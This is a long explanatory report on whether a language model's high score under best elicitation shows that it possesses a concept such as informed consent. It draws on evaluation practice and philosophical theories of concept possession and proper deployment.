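# Whether Capability Evaluations at Best Elicitation Establish That a Model Possesses a Concept

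## What is being inferred when a model does well at its best?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do under stated conditions. Developers, government institutes and university researchers run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and publish the scores. A model's score depends a good deal on how evaluators word the questions, so they often look for wording, tools, settings or extra training that bring out performance the model does not show by default. They call this elicitation. Best elicitation is the most effective method they could find within their budget, though a better one may exist.

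When a model sorts medical cases correctly, people often say that it knows what consent is. This claim attributes a concept to the model. A concept is whatever a thinker uses to think of things as being of a kind, such as "haiku" or "consent". Philosophers disagree about what it takes to possess one, and computer scientists have no agreed standard either. Chen and Lombrozo, writing on how to assess machine understanding, point out that such claims need an account of what understanding is and how to test for it, and that the field has not agreed on one.

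### Models, prompts and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might put the highest probability on "be". To write a reply, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

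Pretraining on an enormous body of text and code produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on selected material, such as questions paired with good answers, or people's rankings of rival answers. Millière and Buckner argue that a model's training objective does not completely describe what the trained model does. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a model cannot have a concept because it only predicts tokens. On their view, resolving disputes about what models can do usually requires studying the trained model itself.

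The prompt is the text a model receives. Sampling is the procedure that chooses each token using the model's probabilities. It can always choose the most likely token, or it can draw at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how often less likely tokens are chosen. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. Some variation persists even at temperature zero, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

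A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with a rule for marking the answers and a way of adding up the marks. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, separate the query, which is the problem itself, from the input, which is the text that reaches the model. In a test of addition the query might be the pair of numbers 23 and 34, and the input "What is 23 + 34?" A prompting strategy is any rule that turns queries into inputs. Write *s* for a strategy, and suppose the benchmark has queries *q*₁ to *q*ₙ with correct answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The model's score under *s* is the fraction of queries for which its answer to *s*(*q*ᵢ) is *y*ᵢ. If the evaluators vary only the prompt, then:

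score at best elicitation = the largest score(*s*) among the strategies *s* that the evaluators tried

The queries stay put while the strategies change. Whatever the evaluators gain by rewriting prompts comes in through *s*.

### An invented test of informed consent

In an invented example, a model must sort a hundred short descriptions of medical cases into "informed consent" and "not informed consent". Informed consent usually means that a patient who is able to decide, and who knows what a treatment involves, freely agrees to it. There are fifty cases of each kind, so random guessing would get about half of them right. With a plain prompt that only asks whether the patient gave informed consent, the model scores 55%. The evaluators then try many prompts on a separate set of practice cases. With the prompt that does best there, the model scores 96% on the original hundred.

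The invented jump of 41 points is deliberately larger than testers usually find, to make the problem easy to see. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports an average improvement of 6% from better-structured prompts, still enough to change the ranking of models on five of seven benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six automatic methods of improving prompts on eight models solving chess puzzles. Depending on the pairing of method and model, play improved, stayed the same or got worse.

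A real study with similar numbers shows why the practice cases are kept in a separate batch. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts for a smaller model, GPT-4.1 Mini. The smaller model had to decide whether a piece of courtroom evidence is hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. The original prompt only asked for a decision. The winning prompt contained a six-step procedure that began by asking whether there was a statement, then whether it was made out of court, then what the party was trying to prove with it. On the 25 cases the researchers used to choose among prompts, accuracy rose from 76% to 96%. On 49 fresh cases it rose from 71.4% to 73.5%, a net gain of one case, because seven wrong answers became right and six right answers became wrong.

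GPT-5 had received results from the 25 cases while it was revising, and the winning prompt won because it did best on them. As a check, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately included test cases in the feedback, and accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they held those cases back. The tests are small and GPT-4.1 Mini dates from April 2025, so the percentages are no guide to current models, but anyone can make the same mistake with any model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts tuning and reporting on the same items among the most common and consequential errors in elicitation. The evaluators in the invented example avoided this error, since their 96% comes from cases that played no part in the choice of prompt.

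### From the score to the concept

So what may one conclude from it? The official guidance is no help at this point, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. The reasoning that people supply for themselves goes something like this:

1. At best elicitation, the model sorted 96 of the 100 cases correctly.
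2. So the model can apply the concept of informed consent.
3. So the model possesses the concept of informed consent.

Neither "so" follows logically from the line before it. The first line is about a hundred answers, the second covers cases that nobody has tried, and the third is about something in the model that would account for its answers. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for reading the results of AI tests, has evaluators begin by deciding whether their claim concerns a criterion or a construct. Roughly, a criterion is something one can measure directly, and a construct is an abstract property that one has to infer from measurements. The number of cases sorted correctly is a criterion, while possession of a concept is a construct and would still have to be inferred after a longer test of the same sort.

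Cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction between performance, which is what a system does on particular occasions, and competence, which is the underlying ability that may or may not explain it. Millière and Buckner hold that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning evidence that further facts can overturn. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), which asks whether language models possess concepts with the key properties of human ones, also records the objection that performance alone is not enough to characterise a system's competence.

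Luck is the easiest of the overturning facts to deal with. Someone flipping a coin would get 55 or more on this test nearly one time in five, so the score with the plain prompt is hardly evidence of anything. The chance of getting 96 or more that way is about three in a trillion trillion. Trying many prompts makes a high score by luck more likely, but the best of a thousand coin-flippers would typically get only about 66. Guessing can still explain individual answers, and it matters more when a test counts one success in many attempts as a pass.

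Help contained in the prompt is harder to assess. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly, but this is not evidence that it can add. No evaluator would write such a prompt on purpose, but prompts can help a model to different degrees. A good prompt for the consent test might only clarify the task, by telling the model to apply the standard of medical ethics and put its answer on the last line. It might instead break informed consent down into a checklist of simpler questions, as the hearsay prompt did for hearsay, and a model could then reach the right label without grasping the concept. A reader cannot tell from the 96% score alone which kind of prompt was used.

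A model can also score well by using a shortcut that works only on the test. Suppose the evaluators drew all their cases from one hospital's files, where valid consent nearly always comes with a signed form. A model could score 96% by looking for the signature, and new cases from the same files would not reveal this. The model would still judge consent valid when a patient had signed under heavy sedation. Harding and Sharadin describe a man named Kevin who seems to be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, but is actually separating well-kept vases from battered ones, and the forgeries happen to be battered. They also cite a 2019 finding that the language model BERT did well on standard tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises largely by relying on simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when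 researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer. Kevin might also have seen the same vases before, with their labels on. The equivalent for language models is contamination, where test items or near copies of them appear in the training text.

A model can also score well without applying a rule consistently. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "Center" and "Count". Each puzzle has a rule to work out and several queries to apply it to. The share of puzzles that the models solved fell steadily as the number of queries they had to get right increased. Some of that decline is to be expected, because a model that is right 96% of the time will get three independent queries right only 88% of the time. But *ConceptARC at Scale* interprets the pattern as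 a sign that models often fail to consistently apply a rule they have inferred. If so, saying that a model "can apply the concept" overstates its ability.

Suppose none of this is happening, and the model can sort cases of every kind without coaching in the prompt or telltale signatures. Whether (3) follows from (2) still depends on the theory of concepts. Some theories require only correct application. Others also require a thinker to draw the right inferences, to be able to say why a case counts, or to stand in some suitable relation to the things the concept is about. So two people could agree on every fact about the model's answers and still disagree about (3).

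A medical student who sorted 96 of the 100 cases correctly would count as knowing what informed consent is. That is reasonable because examiners know that people who can do this on paper can usually also explain a case to a colleague and spot the patient who signed without reading. It is not clear that this knowledge carries over to models. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, points out that scientists have long had to ask the same question about animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, and suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If that is right, the same score is weaker evidence that a model has the concept than that a student does, though the model may still have it.

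### The opposite inference

People also argue in the other direction, that the model does not possess the concept because it cannot apply it. They point out that with the plain prompts ordinary users write, the model scores 55%, little better than chance.

This argument also has gaps. Kevin might be an expert on Ming vases and still misjudge them in a badly lit room. Similarly, a model may do badly because the answer format is awkward or because the question leaves open which standard of consent to use. These are auxiliary factors, which affect the score but are not part of the competence being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a prompt that works badly on a given model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI, argues that a claim about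 a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on some tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

The invented model scored 55% with one prompt and 96% with a better one, on the same cases and with the same weights. Accepting both arguments means saying that it both has and lacks the concept, so at least one argument needs repair. Preferring the higher score is not enough to resolve this, since the better prompt may have removed an obstacle or may have supplied reasoning the model should have done itself.

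### Relying on a model's grasp of harm and consent

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model possesses the concept. A hospital that uses the evaluators' prompt and only sees cases like those in the test can rely on the 96% result. The question becomes important when someone relies on the model for different kinds of cases.

Developers now do so as a matter of policy. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, because judgment can adapt to novel situations. The company accepts that this makes a model's conduct harder to predict and evaluate. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models must be able to generalise and apply broad principles to use good judgment in new situations. When a request could do harm, Anthropic wants Claude to consider, among other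 things, whether the person affected consented, as when a user asks for information that could hurt only that user. The company does not give the ethical words special definitions, and generally means by them what they normally mean in context.

An instruction like that depends heavily on what the model already understands. If Claude has the concept of consent, it can apply the instruction to cases that its writers never thought of. If it has learned to track something that usually accompanies consent, such as a signature or a polite "yes", the instruction will work in familiar cases and fail in strange ones, for which there are no test scores. The opposite mistake also does harm. An evaluator who takes the 55% at face value may dismiss a model that needed only a clearer question. If the capability is dangerous, the evaluator may tell the public that the model lacks it, and the next person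 to try a better prompt will find that the model has it.

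## What is it to possess a concept?

Philosophers' accounts of what it is to possess a concept differ widely, and part of the difficulty is that the word "concept" is ambiguous. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, repeats the logician Gottlob Frege's complaint that people use it sometimes in a psychological sense, sometimes in a logical sense, and sometimes in a confused mixture of the two. In the psychological sense, a concept is something in a thinker's mind, such as a mental symbol for dogs. In the logical sense, it is part of *what* someone thinks, so two people who both think that dogs bark use the same concept. Most accounts of possession work with either sense.

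### Sorting cases and drawing inferences

The account that best fits the consent test treats possessing a concept as having two abilities. Someone who has the concept of a tree can tell trees from other things. They also accept certain inferences, such as from "an old woman swallowed a tree" to "she swallowed a plant". Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), considers this the standard view in twentieth-century English-language philosophy of mind and tries to refute it. Defenders usually require the sorting ability only for concepts of observable things, which excludes concepts such as "and".

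Christopher Peacocke worked the view out in detail in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He tries to state, for a given concept, a possession condition, which is what a thinker must do to have that concept. Fodor quotes his condition for conjunction, the concept that the word "and" expresses. Write *C* for the concept, and *p* and *q* for any two thoughts. The thinker must find three kinds of step compelling:

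- from *p* and *q*, taken separately, to *p C q*
- from *p C q* to *p*
- from *p C q* to *q*

The steps must be "primitively compelling", which means roughly that they seem right to the thinker without support from further reasoning. The thinker must also find them compelling *because* they have these forms, which excludes people who accept the right steps for some unrelated reason.

This view is attractive because it makes possession of a concept testable. A test for informed consent would have to cover both abilities. The invented test of a hundred cases covers only sorting, so an evaluator would need to add questions about inference. Suppose the model sorts 96 cases correctly but then agrees that a patient can give informed consent to an operation without knowing what the operation is. On this view, the model has failed at part of what possessing the concept requires.

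### Favourable conditions and new combinations

Nobody can sort every dog from every non-dog. Fodor points out that some dogs died long ago and left no traces, and that others may look so much like cats that no human could tell the difference. If having the concept of a dog meant sorting all of these correctly, only God would have it. An account that ties having a concept to sorting can sensibly require only that a thinker sorts good examples in favourable conditions. The same goes for inference, since someone who can't follow an argument with a premise half a million words long may still have the concepts in it.

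If possessing a concept depends on what a thinker does in favourable conditions, then the model's 55% score counts for little. Its 96% score counts only if the better prompt worked like good lighting for Kevin, without doing any of the sorting for the model.

Fodor uses the point about favourable conditions to argue against the view that having a concept means being able to recognise its instances. Practically anyone who can think about pets and about fish can think about pet fish. But a goldfish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, and a bowl is a good place to recognise a pet fish but a poor place to look for fish in general. He also imagines a night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers in the dark, so someone could be good at recognising both and very bad at recognising this bird. If the view were right, people would often have two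 concepts but lack their combination. This practically never happens, so Fodor concludes that having a concept isn't an ability of this sort.

A defender can reply that concepts combine through what they refer to. "Pet fish" applies to whatever is both a pet and a fish, and someone who grasps this can think about pet fish without being able to recognise one. This seems right, but a defender who says it concedes that possessing a concept, at least a combined one, does not consist in being able to recognise what it applies to.

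In 1982, Gareth Evans made recombination a condition of having concepts. His generality constraint says that a thinker who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. For example, someone who can think that the patient consented and that the surgeon lied must also be able to think that the surgeon consented and that the patient lied. On this view, a creature that could think "the patient consented" only as a single block wouldn't have a separate concept of consenting. Elisabeth Camp has since distinguished weaker and stronger ways of meeting the constraint. In a weaker version, an animal might think "this fruit is blue" only when it sees a blue fruit, and might be unable to do anything useful with the thought. A stronger version requires the thinker to form new combinations without such a prompt.

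A language model can write almost any sentence, so writing "the surgeon consented" is hardly evidence that it has the concept of consent. A test for the concept would have to check whether the model draws sensible conclusions from unfamiliar combinations, such as a boxer who consents to being punched or a tenant who consents to an inspection. Its score on a hundred hospital cases is little evidence of whether it can do this.

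Recombination is far too weak to be a complete account of possession. A system could freely combine its symbol for consent with all its other symbols and still be wrong about consent in nearly every case. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, suggests that recombination may not be necessary either. He thinks human deliberation could turn out to get its flexibility without freely recombinable parts. If so, he suggests, we should conclude that we were wrong about one of the properties of concepts, not that people had no concepts.

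### Thinking about consent as such

Suppose all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone with a concept of barking things, but no concept of dogs, could sort dogs from everything else without error. To find out which concept they were using, one would have to ask how they would sort a silent dog or a barking cat. Evaluators testing for the concept of informed consent have the same reason to write cases in which a patient signed a form without understanding it.

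Fodor argues that even the ability to sort every possible case correctly doesn't guarantee possession of a concept. Every possible triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and vice versa, so no case, real or imaginary, could distinguish someone who sorts by angles from someone who sorts by sides. Yet a person might have one of these concepts and not the other. The concepts of the number two and the only even prime raise the same problem. Fodor concludes that only sorting *according to a concept* guarantees possession of it. Since nobody can do this without already having the concept, explaining possession in terms of sorting is circular.

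Fodor makes a similar argument about inference. A person might accept the right inferences with "and" as a reflex, or because of a rare disease. Peacocke tries to exclude such people by requiring that a thinker accept the inferences because of their form, but Fodor asks what "form" means. If it means logical form, recognising it involves recognising a conjunction, which requires the concept of conjunction. If it means the bare arrangement of symbols, it cannot be what makes the inference valid, because validity depends on what the symbols mean.

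*Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (2004), a reply to the paper, argues that Fodor's own theory of content is open to the objections he raises against sorting. It also argues that the circle is easy to avoid with functional definitions, of a kind Fodor himself had introduced decades earlier. Roughly, a symbol can count as "and" because of its role in a system's workings, whether or not the system recognises it as conjunction. This is a good reply for "and", whose rules fit on three lines. It is harder to see how it would work for informed consent, because nobody has a complete list of the steps a symbol for consent should take part in.

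Fodor holds that having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs *as such*. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone can think about Granny's favourite animals without having the concept of a dog. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, quotes him applying the same formula to tables and prime numbers, "with perfect generality". On this view, no particular skill or piece of knowledge is part of possessing a concept.

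The formula still leaves an evaluator something to test, because Fodor separates what possession is from how people find out about it. Good sorting may be evidence of possession even though possession doesn't consist in it. A test would have to show that the model's answers come from thinking about consent, and not about signatures or polite agreement. Cases where consent doesn't coincide with these would help. But Fodor also thinks that sorting by a criterion involves a representation of that criterion that plays the right causal role in the sorting, and answers alone can't fully settle whether a model has one.

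### What would seem true to a clearer mind

Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, returns to the idea that correct answers show possession, but he counts only answers that express intuitions, meaning how things seem to someone when they consider a question. An intuition isn't a belief. Two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to a person who has measured them, and a principle can likewise still seem true to a logician who knows that it leads to a paradox.

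Suppose someone understands the word "polygon" well, but it is unclear whether her concept covers triangles and rectangles or only figures with five or more sides. She asks herself whether a triangle could be a polygon. If she fully possesses the concept and is thinking clearly, it will seem to her that it could, since this is true. If it seems to her that it couldn't, she misunderstands the concept. If she has no intuition either way, her understanding is incomplete.

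Much depends on what counts as "thinking clearly". Bealer describes a tribe whose members fall asleep whenever anyone tries to ask them certain questions. After drugs or surgery, they stay awake and answer correctly. He holds that they understood the matter all along, provided the treatment improved their thinking without changing how they understood it. He allows that this could be true even if the laws of nature ruled out any such treatment, because the improvement need only be possible in the broadest sense.

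He makes this precise with a notion he calls a priori stability. Let *p* be a claim about what some property is, for example that being a polygon is the same as being a closed plane figure. Let *l* be the quality of the thinker's cognitive conditions, such as intelligence, attention and memory, and let *c* be the thinker's stock of concepts. The thinker collects intuitions that bear on *p*, builds the best theory of them, tests it against further intuitions and repeats the process. A verdict on *p* is stable if the thinker reaches it at some *l* and *c*, and would reach it again at every better level *l*′ with every larger stock *c*′, while still understanding *p* in the same way. In the simplest version of the account, a thinker who understands *p* fully meets this condition:

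*p* is true if and only if the thinker could reach a stable verdict that *p* is true

A matching condition applies to the claim that *p* is false. The condition's right-to-left direction means that stable verdicts are correct, and its left-to-right direction means that there are no gaps.

Bealer then weakens the left-to-right part, because no one could learn by reflection alone that water is H₂O. For concepts like this one, a thinker needs a reflective grasp of what general sort of thing water is. The thinker must also be able to learn more and more truths about water without changing how they understand the concept. People who can't tell beeches from elms fail this second requirement, because they would eventually become less confused if they kept learning about the two trees.

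Best elicitation fits this account more naturally than any other, because on this account possessing a concept depends on how the thinker would answer in better conditions than usual. Those conditions must leave the model's understanding of the concept unchanged, so evaluators who rewrite the prompt or train the model further need a reason to believe that they have not altered it. A suitable test would give the model many hypothetical cases and check whether its verdicts become stable and correct as it gets more time and better instructions.

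Such a test has two serious difficulties. First, nobody could finish it, because a verdict might always change at some level of intelligence that no one has reached. If the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets, can have no stable answer, then on Bealer's account nobody completely possesses the concept of a set. He finds this disturbing but tolerable. Second, an intuition in his sense is a conscious episode, so if a model has no conscious episodes, it has no intuitions and its correct answers would not count. An evaluator could treat the answers as a substitute, but this would be a different account from Bealer's.

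### Arthritis in the thigh

Anyone who says that possessing a concept depends on making inferences with it also has to say which inferences count. If they all do, two doctors who disagree about anything to do with consent have different concepts of it, which Fodor points out would mean they never really disagreed. If only some do, there must be a principled way to distinguish what belongs to the concept from what is merely true of the things it applies to. Fodor thinks nobody has been able to find one.

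In a thought experiment that Tyler Burge published in 1979, a man who knows a fair amount about arthritis comes to believe that he has it in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so he is mistaken, and it is natural to say that he is mistaken about arthritis. If his error meant that he had some other concept, one that covers thighs as well as joints, his belief might well be true, and a doctor who told him that he couldn't have arthritis there would be talking about something else. So it seems that people can have beliefs about arthritis, and therefore have the concept, while getting something quite central to it wrong. Bealer also reports Burge's example of someone who doesn't know whether a contract has to be in writing.

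Philosophers usually explain these cases by deference. The man intends to talk about whatever doctors call arthritis, so he can borrow the concept from people who understand it. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, argues that this can't be the general explanation. When Isaac Newton developed the calculus, he had many correct thoughts about limits, but his attempts to say what a limit is were confused, and nobody understood limits better whom he could defer to. Judges seem to have reasoned about expected utility before most of them knew any economics. Burge himself imagined a person who knows what everyone else thinks sofas are, but becomes convinced that they are really religious artefacts. She isn't deferring to other people, because she thinks they are wrong.

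Some philosophers respond that talk of Newton's thoughts about limits is only a convenient way of speaking. They may be right, but the man with the sore thigh is a problem for this response. It seems obvious that he couldn't believe he has arthritis without possessing the concept, and that anyone who possesses the concept knows what arthritis is. Yet he believes he has arthritis without knowing what it is, so these claims can't both be true. The simplest solution is to accept that "possess" has two senses. People possess a concept in the undemanding sense if it occurs in their thoughts, and in the demanding sense only if they have an adequate idea of what it is a concept of.

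Greenberg distinguishes *having* a concept from *mastering* it, much as Bealer distinguishes nominal from full possession. For Greenberg, mastery is a disposition that amounts to a tacit appreciation of what makes the concept the one it is. Someone with this disposition can still make mistakes when drunk or distracted, even regularly, because mastery is a matter of competence, not performance.

In *The Possession of Concepts*, Davis (2002) builds his theory on the undemanding sense. He argues that to possess a concept is to have conceived it at some time and to remain able to conceive it. A person who learned about neutrons at school has had the concept ever since, even while thinking about other things. Davis separates possession from understanding and mastery, and he regards theories that require recognition, knowledge or inference as too strong. If he is right, a model that has had one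 real thought about informed consent and could have another possesses the concept, and the difference between 55% and 96% would hardly matter. But this depends on whether a model can conceive anything. People who doubt that a language model has the concept of consent generally doubt that it has thoughts at all, so a definition that assumes it does won't help to persuade them.

Greenberg argues in *Thoughts Without Masters* (2010) that most theories of what a thought is about assume an "achievement view", on which a thinker has thoughts involving a concept because they are disposed to get something right, such as an inference or a classification. He prefers a "responsibility view", on which a thought involves a concept when the thinker is answerable to a standard associated with the concept, whether or not they can meet it. The man with the sore thigh is answerable to the medical standard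 for arthritis, which is why his belief is false. The view explains how a thinker can use a concept even when they use it badly.

It is less clear what makes a thinker answerable to a standard. Greenberg presents the proposal as tentative, and says that society is only one possible source of the standards. A language model that calls a sedated patient's agreement valid consent has broken our standard. But a faulty thermometer that reads 40 degrees on a cold day has also broken our standard, and we do not suppose that it has the concept of temperature. A test score measures how often the model meets the standard. To show that the model is answerable to the standard as the man is, an evaluator would need other evidence, perhaps that the model treats its own errors as errors and corrects related answers when someone points one out.

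### Do these accounts let a language model in?

If the man in Burge's case can have the concept of arthritis because he belongs to a community that uses the word properly, perhaps a system that learned its words from the same community can have it too. Externalists hold that what a thinker's concepts refer to depends partly on things outside the thinker. Social externalists add that it depends partly on how other people use words. On this view, a system could have the concept of arthritis even if it has only dealt with text and has had no contact with patients. Similarly, it would be strange to say that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, didn't understand the word "red".

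Borrowing only works for a system that can already represent things in the world. One argument that only some machines can do this appeals to what they are for. Ruth Millikan and others hold that what a state represents depends on its function. A hospital chatbot whose job is to find out whether a patient has understood and agreed to an operation, and to call a nurse if not, can only do that job well by keeping track of facts about the patient. So it is reasonable to think that some of its internal states represent those facts. A pure language model's job is to continue text in a likely way. If it continues "Consent under heavy sedation is" with "invalid", it may be representing only how such sentences usually continue. On this argument, chatbots can have the concepts that human language expresses, but pure language models can't.

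The pure language model that philosophers had in mind was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Nearly all the models that evaluators now test have also been fine-tuned, so the argument arguably groups them with chatbots. The argument also matters for elicitation, because it counts only the functions that shaped the system, not uses that someone finds for it afterwards. A clever prompt could therefore raise a pure language model's score to 96% without bringing it any closer to having the concept, while training on the same task might give it the concept. Many people would find it strange that two systems could give the same answers and yet only one have the concept. Supporters of the functional view would reply that people draw this distinction all the time. For example, they don't call a stone that happens to keep a door open a defective doorstop when it rolls away.

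Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that models fail a more basic requirement. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". Whether she has said something about an animal or about sports equipment depends on which she had in mind, even if everyone else can see a baseball bat there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all language, since any string of marks could have meant something else. The intentions can be very modest. For Sita's words to be about the animal, it is enough that a thought about it leads her to speak.

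They hold that models lack even these modest intentions. A model processes numerical codes for tokens, training rewards it only for predicting more tokens, and the code for "bat" is the same whichever kind of bat is in question. Its replies seem meaningful because readers supply a meaning, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like a sentence. If this is correct, the model in the consent test made no judgments and simply produced the string "informed consent" where a competent judge would have written it.

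Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer an externalist reply. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. She knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something false about him, since Gödel proved it. On this view, she refers to Peano because she picked up the name from people who use it for him, and language models pick up their words from the same people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a word requires an intention to borrow it. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. But this example shows only that a new intention can break the link between a name and its original bearer. The two sides disagree about whether maintaining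 that link requires an intention.

The word "bat" starts out with the same code in every sentence, but a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then mixes in information from the surrounding words. As a result, the model's internal state for "bat" is different in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This doesn't show that the model has two concepts, but it means the shared starting code is no reason to be sure that it has none.

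Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term that people can define in more or less demanding ways. A narrow definition might require only the ability to combine representations freely, and would cover young children, computational systems and perhaps some animals. A rich one might require everything he finds in human conceptual thought, including working memory, deliberate control of attention, and the use of concepts to run simulations in systems for perception, movement and emotion. Current chatbots don't run such simulations in the way humans do, although he leaves open whether a model that has learned how colours resemble one another could already run simple simulations of them. He recommends stating which set of features one means by "concept", and then saying what those features explain.

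This is good advice for evaluators, and it would end some disputes in which people are only using the word differently, but not the dispute with Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who doubt that a model contains anything for the definitions to describe. For evaluators willing to choose an account, the table lists what to look for in the case of informed consent.

| What possession consists in | Evidence that would support it | What the 96% score contributes |
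|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases and accepting certain inferences | Correct sorting in favourable conditions, and correct answers about what follows from consent | Good evidence of sorting, if the prompt only clarified the task; nothing on inference |
| Free recombination (a necessary condition only) | Sensible conclusions about consent in unfamiliar combinations, such as boxing or tenancy | Very little, since every case is medical |
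| Being able to think about consent as such | Answers that follow consent when signatures and polite agreement point the other way, and signs of a representation of consent that guides them | Some, if the cases contain no such giveaways |
| Intuitions that would track the truth in good conditions | Verdicts on imaginary cases that settle on the truth as conditions improve, while understanding stays the same | One reading, at one level of conditions |
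| Having conceived the concept and still being able to | A single real thought about consent, and the ability to have another | Little, unless there is already reason to think that the model has thoughts |
| Being answerable to the standard for consent | Signs that the standard applies to the model itself, such as treating its own errors as errors | It shows that the model often meets the standard, which a thinker can be answerable to without meeting |
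| Having a suitable function and sharing the community's word | A training history that gave the model a job involving consent, and a readiness to adjust its usage to match other people's | Evidence of matching usage; nothing on function |
| The full set of human conceptual abilities | Working memory, control of attention, and simulation that draws on perception and emotion | Almost nothing |

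## What separates mere from proper deployment of a concept?

To deploy a concept is to use it in thinking or speaking, for example by judging that a sedated patient did not consent. People sometimes get the right result without knowing what they are doing. Philosophers have no settled name for this, so this report uses "mere deployment" for use that fits a concept on some occasion for reasons other than the user's grasp of it. In proper deployment, the use fits because the user grasps the concept, so it tends to hold up across the cases the concept covers.

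### Using a concept and using it correctly

"Mere" and "proper" could also suggest a different contrast, between using a concept at all and using it correctly. In *Deferential Concepts*, Recanati imagines asking his teacher whether Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, and what the word means. (A synecdoche is a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, as in "all hands on deck".) He defers to his teacher for the word's meaning, so his question is about synecdoches, although he could hardly pick one out. The man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh also deploys a concept, but misapplies it.

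A thinker can misapply a concept only if there is a difference between correct and incorrect use that doesn't depend on what seems right to that thinker. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a Claude model that began to use the name "Golden Gate Bridge" to describe its own physical form after researchers directly altered its internal activity. Some philosophers would call this an error because other people can assess the model's words. On the functional view, it is an error because a state whose function was to represent the bridge was now active for something else. *Mechanistic Indicators* treats it as plausible that language models meet this condition for misapplying a concept on either view.

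A model might use a concept and still be wrong. A doctor who misjudges a case at the end of a night shift has used the concept of consent incorrectly, but nobody would say she lacks a grasp of it. Someone who labels the same case correctly by flipping a coin hasn't used the concept at all. The working definitions distinguish being right because one grasps the concept from being right for some other reason. A test score counts correct answers, but evaluators don't know why those answers were correct.

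### Success that manifests competence

Ernest Sosa has built a theory of knowledge around a similar distinction. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (Marshall 2016), he calls an attempt "apt" if its success manifests the competence of whoever makes it. An archer's shot is apt if it hits the target through skill rather than luck. Sosa treats a judgment as an attempt to be right through competence, so a quiz-show contestant who guesses hasn't made a judgment, even though she is trying to give the true answer.

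Sosa finds the idea in Aristotle, who observed that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or under another person's supervision. To be proficient in grammar, they must produce it from their own knowledge of grammar. Success under supervision falls short of proficiency even though it isn't lucky. A pupil whose teacher whispers every word ending will write perfect Latin while the teacher is there, but the knowledge of Latin is the teacher's. An evaluator who writes a detailed checklist into the prompt may be supplying the knowledge in the same way.

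Competence must explain success, not just occur alongside it. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. The archer is competent and the arrow hits the target, but only by luck. Similarly, a model taking the consent test could misread "the patient was not told about the risks" as "the patient was told about the risks", reason sensibly to the verdict "informed consent", and then garble its last line so that the marking program records "not informed consent". The recorded answer is correct and the model may well understand consent, but its understanding doesn't explain why the answer is correct.

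On Sosa's account, an archer's complete competence has three parts: skill, shape (whether the archer is tired or alert) and situation (distance and light). A better prompt might improve a model's shape or situation without changing its skill. Sosa also points out that an archer who only ever shot from a foot away would be extremely reliable but not very impressive. Similarly, if the winning prompt works only on short, plainly written cases, the 96% shows only that the model is reliable on easy cases.

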